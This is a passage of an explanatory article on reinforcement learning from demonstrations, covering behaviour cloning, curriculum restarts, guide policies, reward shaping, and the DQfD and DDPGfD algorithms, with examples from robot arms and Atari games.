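# Reinforcement learning from demonstrations and the reward it presupposes

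## Demonstrations, rewards and how reinforcement learning uses both

Reinforcement learning from demonstrations is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task from recordings of a teacher doing it and from a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of the program's own attempts. People write the reward function before training begins. The recordings show the program what good behaviour looks like, so it needs much less trial and error. The reward lets it keep improving once it can do roughly what the teacher did, and sometimes lets it surpass the teacher. Researchers have used these methods for robot arms, simulated football, Atari games and Go. The methods work as intended only when the recordings and the reward describe the same task.

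### The task as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. Suppose a household robot has to move a mug from the counter to the dishwasher rack. The state at each moment consists of the robot's joint angles, the mug's position and whether the gripper is open. The robot chooses an action, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The mug may slip, so a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

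After each action, the robot receives a reward. A simple reward function for this task gives 1 when the mug stands upright on the rack and 0 at every other step. This reward is predefined because people set it before training and the learner does not infer it from a teacher.

The learner's goal is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task), with later rewards discounted. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

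r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a robot that racks the mug on its 50th step has a return of about 0.61, and one that needs 100 steps has about 0.37. The discount therefore gives faster robots a higher return, even though the reward has no term for speed.

A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. To compare actions, many algorithms estimate action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. When the gripper has closed around the mug, lifting and letting go both earn an immediate reward of 0, but lifting has the higher action value because it leads towards the rack. For the best possible policy, the action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

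Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward function and P is the transition function. The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Learning algorithms start from rough guesses of Q and use experience to move the left side of the equation towards the right side. Once the values are accurate, the robot only has to pick the action with the highest value.

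### Copying the teacher without a reward

A demonstration is a recording of a teacher, either a person or another program, doing the task, as a sequence of states and actions. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several ways of recording people. Someone can push the robot's arm through the motion by hand, or steer it with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset. Someone can also do the task with their own body while sensors record their movements. This is easiest for the teacher, but engineers must still map those movements to actions the robot can execute.

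The simplest way to use such recordings is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the teacher's action from the state, without any reward. The algorithm splits the recordings into state-action pairs and adjusts the policy until it assigns high probability to the action the teacher took in each state. For the mug, the training data consists of thousands of pairs such as "gripper here, mug there, the teacher moved left".

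The clone can run into trouble when it acts on its own. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that new examples resemble the training examples, but a policy's actions determine which states it meets next. If the clone closes the gripper a centimetre off and knocks the mug over, the mug is now on its side. A competent teacher may never have recorded that situation, so the clone's next action is likely to be worse.

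*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a clone can do than its teacher. Suppose the clone picks a different action from the teacher with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. The clone's total penalty can then exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε, because each of the T steps has a chance of about ε of being the first slip, and after a slip every remaining step, up to T of them, may go wrong. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, a predictor facing unrelated examples would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound for the clone allows 10.

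Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), runs the clone, collects the teacher's correct actions for the states the clone reached, adds them to the training data and trains again. The excess cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action adds to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. A nudged mug is easy to straighten, so u is small. If the mug breaks, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) similarly shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm that queries the teacher during training can do better than behaviour cloning. DAgger also needs the teacher to stay available throughout training, which is expensive when the teacher is a person.

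These are worst cases, and the evidence on ordinary practice is mixed. In experiments with simulated bodies under partial observation, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found cloning competitive on an easier task, a walker, but weak on a humanoid and a dog, where errors grew strongly with task length. Earlier work had found little such growth. The paper suggested that the growth comes mainly from a policy class that cannot represent what the teacher does, more than from a shortage of recordings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) showed that when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces a robot applies, the clone's error can grow exponentially with task length even if the physical system is stable, although wide coverage in the teacher's data avoids this.

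Robotics still uses cloning. Most current systems predict a short run of future actions at once, called a "chunk", and carry out some or all of it before taking a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common justification, that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, using 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as one that used chunks. So chunking does reduce compounding error, but apparently not because it involves fewer decisions. The researchers also found that the best predictor of a person's action was what the camera had seen ten steps earlier. A human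 teacher's behaviour therefore depends on more than the present state, so it is only approximately a policy in the formal sense.

Even a perfect clone would only reproduce the teacher's behavior. If the teacher took 100 steps to put the mug on the rack, the clone will too, and nothing in its training indicates that 50 steps would be better.

### What the learner receives

Another way to use demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a teacher's behaviour and then looks for a policy that scores well under it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the teacher is trying, not always successfully, to maximise an unknown weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Its algorithm finds a policy that performs about as well as the teacher under those unknown weights.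 It does not necessarily recover the weights, because different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

| Setting | Demonstrations | Reward function | Reward labels on the demonstrations | Can the learner surpass the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | None | Predefined | No demonstrations to label | Yes, if it finds good behaviour unaided |
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | None | No | No; the teacher's actions are the target |
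| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Inferred from the teacher | No | Usually aims only to match the teacher |
| Reinforcement learning from demonstrations | Yes | Predefined | In some methods | Yes, as measured by the predefined reward |

Reward labels are optional in the last row because the learner collects its own rewards when it practises, or uses other data that include them. The qualification about measurement matters more. A robot that racks the mug in 50 steps surpasses a teacher who took 100 because it earns a higher discounted reward, regardless of what the teacher would think of how it handled the mug.

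Researchers use the same term for different rows of the table. Ravichandar and colleagues use "learning from demonstration" for robots that acquire skills by imitating an expert, and note that such learning alone cannot exceed the teacher's abilities. Abbeel and Ng treat the phrase as a synonym of "imitation learning" and "apprenticeship learning". Other researchers have used it for learners that also receive a reward. In the sections below, "reinforcement learning from demonstrations" always refers to the last row of the table, where the reward is predefined, and methods that imitate without a reward are called by their own names.

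### From pole balancing to deep learning

In the 1990s, Stefan Schaal, one of the researchers who gave the phrase its broader sense, asked in *Learning From Demonstration* which part of a reinforcement learner a demonstration should initialise. One test was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the learner had to swing it back and forth to build up momentum. A teacher supplied five successful trials. A learner whose policy started from these trials could swing the pendulum this way at once, but took as long as one without demonstrations to learn to hold it upright. The demonstrations helped much more when the learner used them to build a model of how the pendulum moved and practised in that model, with five simulated trials after every real one. It then needed only two or three real trials. A physical robot arm that otherwise needed 10 to 20 practice trials to balance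 a pole succeeded on its first after watching a person do it for 30 seconds.

In Schaal's simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the demonstration gave the learner a safe starting policy, and the reward determined the policy it ended up with. The reward was a formula that penalised movement of the cart, tilt of the pole and the force used. The policy Schaal extracted from a demonstration kept the pole up, but with gentle corrections. After about two minutes of learning, the corrections for a given tilt or drift were between three and ten times as strong, and the policy was nearly the best possible under the formula. On harder motions, copying alone could fail. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) gave a robot arm the pendulum task. Mimicking the demonstrated motion was not enough, and the robot needed a planner with a learned model and a reward function to work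 out a policy.

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability* (Taylor, Suay and Chernova, 2011) separated the contributions of demonstrations and rewards more clearly. The task was Keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents, and the reward is the time the ball stays in play. A person played 20 episodes, lasting less than three minutes in total, and a program condensed these into four if-then rules, which biased an ordinary reinforcement learner. The learner needed 13.5 hours of simulated play to reach episodes of 14 seconds without the rules, and between 7.9 and 10.1 hours with them, depending on how it used them.

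The final scores were much closer together, at 14.3 seconds without demonstrations and 15.1 to 16.0 with them, and every learner beat the teacher's average of 10.4. Taylor and colleagues then handicapped a teacher, once by running the game about five times too fast and once by forbidding one kind of pass. The demonstrations became less than half as long and learning slowed down, but the learners still finished at about 16 seconds, so the poor teaching did no lasting harm in this game. This is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning could also solve Keepaway without demonstrations, and the human players were trying to do just what the reward measured.

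Piot, Geist and Pietquin named this setting "Reinforcement Learning with Expert Demonstrations" in their 2014 paper *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*. Their algorithm learns from fixed data, without interacting with the environment. The teacher's demonstrations contain states and actions but no rewards, while a separate set of experience includes rewards. The algorithm seeks action values that approximately satisfy the Bellman equation on the experience with rewards and also rank the teacher's action above the alternatives in each demonstrated state. Piot and colleagues argue that these two requirements are compatible because the teacher is close to optimal under the reward. Since the teacher may not be quite optimal, they let the algorithm violate the ranking, with a penalty.

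Researchers then used deep neural networks to apply the idea to larger problems. AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind published in 2016, first learned to predict 30 million moves by expert players and then improved by playing against itself. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) combined the Bellman equation with imitation of human players in a deep network. They tested the network on 42 Atari games, and it surpassed the best human demonstration in 14.

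Hester and colleagues credit Piot and colleagues with the name and state the condition that defines the setting: "rewards are given by the environment used by the demonstrator". This condition causes little trouble in an Atari game, because the game keeps the score and a person playing to win has much the same goal as the learner. The kitchen robot's environment has no score until an engineer writes one, and the person who steers the arm for the recordings may never have read it. She may set the mug down softly and leave room for the plates. A reward of 1 for an upright mug includes nothing for either, and the discount lowers her return for every moment she spends on them.

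## How demonstrations help a learner find sparse rewards

A reward of 1 for an upright mug on the rack is also hard to find. It is sparse, meaning the learner receives it only after completing all or much of the task. Until the robot racks a mug upright by chance, every attempt earns 0, so the robot can't learn from the rewards which movements are better.

Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from four actions, and a single mistake ends the attempt. A learner that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, so it needs about 1.1 trillion episodes on average to get its first reward. At a thousand episodes a second, that would take about 35 years.

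A behaviour-cloned policy can greatly shorten the search. If a task takes 20 correct actions in a row and the policy picks the right one 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of episodes, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from. A less accurate clone helps much less, since at 50% per step it succeeds about once in a million episodes.

The learner can also practise the end of the task first. If it starts one step before the goal, in a state from the recording, it finds the right action after about four tries. If one success is enough to learn that action, the learner can then start two steps before the goal, where it again has only one new action to find. After 20 such stages, or about 80 episodes, it can do the whole task. Real learners need many more successes per stage, but even a thousand, at four tries each, would take only 80,000 episodes in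 total.

### Restarting from demonstrated states

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) applies this idea to an Atari game in which the player searches a series of chambers for keys and diamonds. To reach the first reward, a key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

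Salimans and Chen recorded about 15 minutes of play, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes, and scored 71,500. Because the game runs in an emulator, a program can load any moment of the recording and let the learner play on from there. Training began with 1,024 copies of the game, all starting near the end of the recording. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the game score and never trained it to copy the recorded actions. Whenever at least 20% of the attempts matched or beat the score in the recording from that point on, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier. Training continued until the learner was playing from the beginning.

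The learner finished with 74,500 points. It beat the teacher partly by collecting more diamonds, and it also found that a key reappears after enough time, which opened a different route. Salimans and Chen call this "a feature of the game" that they had not known about, while OpenAI calls it "a flaw in the emulator" in the notes it published with the code. The method reinforces using the key in either case, because doing so raises the score.

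They also measured the saving on a simpler problem, a walk along a cliff where one of two actions leads forward and the other leads over the edge. Training time grew exponentially with the length of the walk without restarts, but only with the square of the length when restarts were used. An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), had claimed linear growth. Both descriptions fit the 20-step example. The number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of actions grows with the square of the number of steps because later stages have longer episodes.

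OpenAI distinguishes exploration, which means finding a sequence of actions that earns a reward, from learning, which means remembering the sequence and adapting it to similar situations. Restarts remove most of the exploration, but the learning is still hard. A learner that starts earlier in the recording rarely reaches exactly the recorded state later on, so it has to recognise that a slightly different state calls for the same behaviour. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and some runs never converged. When the evaluation forced the game to repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the average score dropped to 10,000. The method also did much worse on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

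In *Automatic Curricula via Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Dai, Hofmann and Williams adapted restarts to simulated robot arms that face new block positions in each episode. They divided each demonstration into sections and started episodes from random states in the last section, then in the one before it, and so on. Once the learner had mastered every section, it practised from the task's ordinary starting positions. When it began with a cloned policy, it learned to pick up and place a block from as few as one demonstration. It took 20 to learn block stacking, which Nair and colleagues had earlier approached with a mix of imitation and reward. The method assumes that the teacher makes no unnecessary detours, so that later states in the recording are closer to the goal.

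Restarts do not change which policy is best, because the reward and transition probabilities in the Bellman equation do not depend on where an episode starts. If lifting the mug is the best action once the gripper has closed around it, it is best whether the robot reached for the mug itself or a simulator put the gripper there. Restarts determine which states the learner practises in, and therefore how soon it learns their values. They can still affect the policy it ends up with, because training time is finite and a neural network may represent some states better than others.

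### Reaching useful states without a reset

An engineer can restart a game from a saved state, but cannot put a physical robot back into the middle of a movement with every joint at its recorded speed. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a second policy, the "guide policy", to bring the learner to useful states. The guide can be a clone of the teacher or a hand-written program, but it has to be better than random. It controls the first part of each episode, and the learner controls the rest. The guide's part is nearly the whole episode at first and shrinks as results improve, until the learner does the whole task.

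When Uchendu and colleagues copied the guide into the learner at the outset, using an algorithm that relies on action values, performance fell sharply. The copied policy was good, but the action values were still random, and training the policy on them soon destroyed its abilities.

In a test of the method, a simulated arm had to pick a particular object from a tabletop and received a reward only for grasping it. The table gives success rates after training. QT-Opt, a reinforcement learning algorithm based on action values, also had the demonstrations in its training data.

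| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | QT-Opt | QT-Opt with jump-start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| 200 | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

The results for QT-Opt alone varied widely between runs, so the differences among them mean little. The last column is more informative, as it shows that 20 demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000. A guide made from 20 recordings rarely grasps the right object, but it often brings the arm near enough for the learner to earn a reward. Behaviour cloning needed the larger number because it had to learn the entire grasp from the recordings.

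Uchendu and colleagues also tried handing control to the learner at a random moment in each episode. On the grasping tasks, the learner improved more slowly than with a gradual handover but did equally well in the end, which suggests that reaching good states matters more than the order in which the learner practises them. But Salimans and Chen found the gradual order vital. The length of the task may explain part of the difference. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal in a medium-sized maze, the gradual handover scored 87 and the random one 56 after training on 100,000 recorded steps.

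A fixed schedule can move too fast or too slowly for the learner. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, count how often the learner has come close to each state in a demonstration. The last state with enough visits, for example 100, marks the limit of what the learner can reach reliably. The program then picks a random goal from the states around that limit, within about 10% of the demonstration's length. The learner tries to reach this goal, and a cloned policy then takes over and explores further. Every episode starts where a demonstration started, so the method doesn't need to recreate states from the middle of a demonstration.

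With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, the method reached the highest success rates on difficult simulated manipulation tasks. Its performance dropped when the goal was always the final one, or when the goals advanced on a timetable regardless of the learner's progress. The method also beat jump-starting. That result does not apply directly to the original jump-starting method, because Duan and colleagues replayed recordings in place of a guide policy and shortened them on a uniform schedule.

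Their learner also has a different training objective. It practises reaching states from the demonstrations and receives a penalty based on the estimated number of steps remaining. When it later faces a new situation, a predictor trained on the demonstrations supplies the final goal. The teacher's end states therefore help define success, whereas in Salimans and Chen's method they are only starting points for practice.

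### Rewarding progress towards the teacher's states

Shaping gives the learner extra rewards along the way. A careless bonus can change the task, since a robot that earns something for every grasp may pick up the mug and put it down indefinitely. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state according to how promising it looks. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

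F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 0.2 when the open gripper is beside the mug and 0.5 when it has closed around the mug. The reward for grasping the mug is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, and the reward for letting go is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32. With the second reward discounted, the total is about −0.04, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly grasping and releasing the mug.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

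[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. For an episode of T steps, the sum is therefore γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No policy can change the state it starts in, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The same argument applies from any state s, where shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s) and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

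Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and colleagues with the proof and describe how to get Φ from demonstrations. In Brys's earlier method, an action's potential is highest in a state where the teacher demonstrated it, and falls along a bell curve as the state moves away from that one. If the teacher closed the gripper 2 centimetres from the mug, closing it at 2.1 centimetres has a high potential and closing it at 20 centimetres has almost none.

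Because this potential also depends on the action, the sum leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the learner's first action. The learner has to add the potential back to its estimates before comparing actions. With that correction, the best policy is again unchanged.

Similarity to individual recordings is a poor guide when the recordings are noisy or contradict each other. Suay and colleagues therefore used inverse reinforcement learning to summarise the recordings as a reward, which they used as the potential function Φ. This inferred reward only gives the learner hints about the task, which the predefined reward still determines.

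They tested this in a maze with imperfect demonstrations. Rewards were negative, so a score closer to 0 was better. In the first episode, the learner with a fixed potential scored about −8,000, far worse than an ordinary learner's −3,700. Over the whole run, however, it lost 38% less reward than the ordinary learner. By the last episode it scored −166 and the ordinary learner −223, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This fits the theory, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same but not that the learner starts well. A misleading potential can slow the learner down, because the learner must gather enough of the real reward to correct for it.

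### What theory proves about the savings

The proofs of faster learning require the demonstrations, or the guide made from them, to cover the states that a good policy passes through. Uchendu and colleagues measure coverage by dividing how often the best policy is in a state at a given step of the episode by how often the guide is there at that step. C is the largest such ratio over all states and steps. If the best policy has the mug in its gripper at step 30 in 90% of episodes and the guide does in 9%, the ratio for that state is 10. If the guide never gets there, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The guide may choose the wrong actions in all of these states, as long as it visits them.

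The simplest exploration methods mostly follow current estimates and sometimes act at random. On some tasks, the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the task's length. Uchendu and colleagues prove that a guide with finite C reduces this to polynomial growth. More careful exploration methods achieve polynomial growth without a guide by favouring actions whose value is still uncertain, but they need good estimates of that uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks that process camera images.

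Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, study a learner that has recorded data with rewards and can also practise. Their algorithm fits action values to both kinds of data, follows the resulting policy to collect more, and repeats. If the fitted values satisfy the Bellman equation on the recordings and along the learner's own path, the learner is already about as good as any policy the recordings cover. Otherwise its path must have led somewhere unfamiliar, and the new data will correct the values there. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best return is, up to logarithmic factors,

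C² · V² · H³ · d · log|F| / ε²

Here V is the highest possible return, H is the number of steps, d measures the environment's complexity, and |F| is the number of candidate value functions. C again measures coverage, this time by how large Bellman errors can be along the best policy's path relative to those on the recordings. Doubling C quadruples the number of samples required. The recordings may contain plenty of bad behaviour as long as they also contain good behaviour.

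In an experiment on Montezuma's Revenge with 100,000 recorded steps, this hybrid algorithm learned nearly ten times faster than an exploration method that used no recordings. When half of the recorded steps came from random play, behaviour cloning failed completely, but the hybrid algorithm still made use of the data.

The bound does not prove that recordings always reduce the number of samples needed. Song and colleagues cite a result by Xie and colleagues that, in the worst case, recordings save no samples when the learner stores a separate value for every state and action. Song and colleagues instead claim a computational advantage for their method, because it needs only ordinary regression, while earlier methods with comparable guarantees were impractical to run. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does prove a saving in samples for a related setting. It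 also points out that if the recordings miss every near-optimal policy, the hybrid guarantee can be much worse than the guarantee for learning without recordings.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) makes a stronger assumption, that the teacher is close to optimal under the reward, and gets a simpler result. It analyses a learner that is penalised for deviating from a clone of the teacher. The number of practice episodes grows as 1/ε² without demonstrations and as 1/(ε²N) with N demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut the bound on practice episodes to a tenth.

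For tasks with a limited number of states, the clone in this analysis has an exact formula. If the teacher visited state s n(s) times and took action a on n(s, a) of those visits, the clone takes that action with probability

(n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A)

where A is the number of available actions. The added terms leave some probability for actions the teacher never took. In the 20-step example, one demonstration gives the clone a 2/5 chance of being right at each step, and it succeeds about once in 91 million episodes. With 26 demonstrations the chance is 27/30, or 90%, which is the clone that succeeds in 12% of episodes. A hundred demonstrations bring its success rate to about 56%.

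### Finding rewards without demonstrations

A simulator can also create useful starting states without a teacher. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms for tasks such as inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg. Their program, OmniReset, generates four kinds of starting state: the gripper somewhere above the table, the gripper close to the object, the object held firmly, and the object almost in its final position. It produces the last kind by putting the object at the goal and knocking it loose with small random forces. Each episode starts from a state chosen at random from all of these, with no schedule.

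The learner nevertheless worked backwards, succeeding first from states near the goal and then from states farther away, much like Salimans and Chen's learner but without a recording. Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each had 100 successful demonstrations. One of these methods restarted from demonstrated states. The three methods made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place, but they struggled when it could start anywhere across a wider area, while OmniReset succeeded consistently. OmniReset needed many parallel simulations. With fewer, the learner could finish the task from near the goal but not do the whole task.

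OmniReset still depends on human knowledge. People specify the object, its goal and the robot's workspace, and a separate program has to find workable grasps, which is difficult for complicated shapes. The reward also includes terms for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to the goal, so it is not purely sparse. These terms depend on the current state instead of the change between states, so the cancellation argument for potentials does not apply to them.

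The policies transferred unevenly to real robots. In simulation, given exact object positions, they succeeded in 90% to 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, twisting in a leg and fitting a drawer. Yin and colleagues then used 80,000 simulated episodes to train policies that work from camera images. On a physical arm, these succeeded in 85% of attempts with the peg, 56% with the leg and 15% with the drawer. Behaviour cloning from 100 real demonstrations succeeded in about 2% of attempts on each task, though it had far less data and no practice.

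For a task that engineers can simulate well, varied starting states and enough computing power can therefore let a learner find the reward without demonstrations. Yin and colleagues expect that demonstrations, where they exist, could speed up their method further. A robot that has to learn in a real kitchen cannot begin thousands of episodes with the mug already tilted over the rack, and a few recordings are a much easier way to get it to that position.

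## Demonstrations in the replay buffer and the value function

Restarts and guide policies use recordings to bring the learner to useful states. A learner can also train on the recorded steps as if they were its own experience. Algorithms that estimate action values allow this because the Bellman equation applies to every action in every state, regardless of who took it.

These algorithms usually store experience in a replay buffer as transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The program repeatedly draws a small batch of transitions and adjusts a neural network so that its action values come closer to satisfying the Bellman equation. New transitions gradually overwrite old ones. An engineer can add recordings of a teacher racking mugs to the same buffer, which gives the learner examples of the reward before it has racked a mug itself.

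In Atari games, Hester and colleagues found that filling the buffer with demonstrations at the start was not enough. Their method, DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), also trains on the demonstrations before practice begins, teaches the value function to rank the teacher's actions highest, and never deletes the demonstrations from the buffer.

### Pretraining and the margin loss

DQfD makes 750,000 updates to its network using only the demonstrations. It aims to perform acceptably from its first action, which matters on real systems, such as data centres, that have no accurate simulator to practise in.

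Ordinary Q-learning works badly at this stage. In each recorded state the teacher took one of 18 possible actions, so the data contain nothing about the other 17. The network still gives those actions values, which start out arbitrary. Suppose the highest value in state s′ is 5 and belongs to an untried action that would really earn nothing. The update for the previous state uses that value, so with a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99 its target is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. The state before that moves towards 4.90, and so on back through the recording. Nothing in the data corrects the original 5, because the teacher never took that action. Hester and colleagues call such values "ungrounded".

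The margin loss, which they took from Piot and colleagues, deals with this by comparing the teacher's action with the alternatives:

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the teacher's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose three actions have values of 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and the teacher took the first. Adding the margin gives 2.0, 3.3 and 1.8, so the loss is the largest of these minus the value of the teacher's action, or 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Training reduces the loss by raising the first action's value and lowering the second's. The loss reaches 0 once the value of the teacher's action is at least 0.8 higher than every other. The highest value in each recorded state then belongs to an action whose consequences are in the data, so the accidental 5 no longer spreads.

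The margin loss would not be enough by itself, because it only compares actions within one state. Values of around 3 in one state and 300 in the next can satisfy it perfectly while violating the Bellman equation. The learner would imitate well at first, but its values would be a poor basis for improvement. DQfD therefore minimises a sum of four losses:

- The one-step Q-learning loss makes an action's value agree with the reward and the value of the next state.
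- The ten-step loss does the same with the rewards of ten successive steps and the value of the state after them. It carries a reward back along the recording much faster.
- The margin loss ranks the teacher's action first.
- A small penalty on the network's weights discourages it from memorising the few demonstrations.

The first three loss terms have equal weight. In tests on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert*, removing the margin loss made the learner's initial performance much worse and slowed its improvement. Removing the ten-step loss hurt initial performance nearly as much.

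### Keeping the demonstrations

After pretraining, the learner starts to play and adds its own transitions to the buffer. Its newer transitions eventually overwrite its older ones, but the demonstrations are never overwritten. The margin loss still applies only to the demonstrations.

The share of demonstrations in each batch varies in DQfD, because the program samples a transition more often when the network's prediction for it was far off. Each transition's priority is the size of that error plus a constant, which is 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the learner's own steps. The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.4. With an error of 0.1, a demonstrated step has a priority of 1.1 and the learner's own step 0.101, so the program draws the demonstrated one about 2.6 times as often. With an error of 5, it draws the demonstrated one only about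 8% more often. The larger constant therefore mostly keeps the learner revisiting demonstrated steps that it already predicts well.

The proportion of demonstrations settled at a nearly constant level on most games, but rose during training on the hardest ones, such as *Pitfall* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hester and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations become more useful as the learner reaches new screens.

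"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" also compares DQfD with three simpler methods on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert*. One filled the buffer with demonstrations once, and another kept mixing them into the batches but had no imitation term. Both did much worse than DQfD. The third used a different loss to move the learner towards the teacher's actions. It did better than the other two but still worse than DQfD in both games.

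### What the Atari experiments found

Hester and colleagues chose 42 games at random. A person played each one 3 to 12 times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. The baseline was a strong Q-learning program with the same type of network, prioritised sampling and ten-step returns, but no demonstrations. They also trained a pure imitator, which never played during training.

DQfD did better than the baseline over the first million steps on 41 of the 42 games. The baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD had a higher mean score than the imitator on 39 games. It surpassed the teacher's best episode on 14 games, but on 13 it did not surpass the teacher's worst.

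The table shows how much the result depended on the game. Learners' scores are averages over the best three million steps of training.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation only | No demonstrations | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero* | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| *Road Runner* | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 34,900 | 576 | 0 | 4,638 |
| *Private Eye* | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
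| *Video Pinball* | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

By this measure, the baseline ended up ahead of DQfD on 22 of the 42 games. The demonstrations gave an early advantage in almost every game, but a lasting one mainly where rewards were hard to find. In *Video Pinball*, DQfD finished far behind the baseline. The experiments do not isolate the cause, but the teacher was much weaker than the baseline. In *Road Runner*, programs usually get superhuman scores through an exploit that looks very different from human play. DQfD also far outscored its teacher there, despite having the smallest set of demonstrations.

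The reward in these experiments was not quite the game score. Earlier Q-learning programs cut every reward down to at most 1, which kept training stable but made a reward of 25,000 in *Private Eye* worth no more than one of 10. A person playing for points would obviously treat them differently. To bring the learner's reward closer to the teacher's, Hester and colleagues used

sign(r) · log(1 + |r|)

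With natural logarithms, 10 points become about 2.4 and 25,000 points become about 10.1. The larger reward is now worth more, but the scale is still heavily compressed. Five rewards of 10 add up to about 12, so before discounting the learner prefers them to a single reward of 25,000, which a player who wanted the highest score would choose. All three programs in the comparison used this reward, so it does not explain the differences between them.

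### Sparse rewards for robot arms

Q-learning picks the action with the highest value, which is easy with 18 actions but hard when an action is a set of joint speeds. Actor-critic algorithms handle this with two networks. The critic estimates action values, and the actor (the policy) learns to choose actions with high estimated values. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) put demonstrations into the replay buffer of DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm.

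DDPGfD keeps the demonstrations permanently and gives them a sampling bonus, as DQfD does. It also uses returns over several steps and makes 40 learning updates for each step the robot takes. It has no margin loss or other imitation term, so the demonstrations affect the policy only through the critic.

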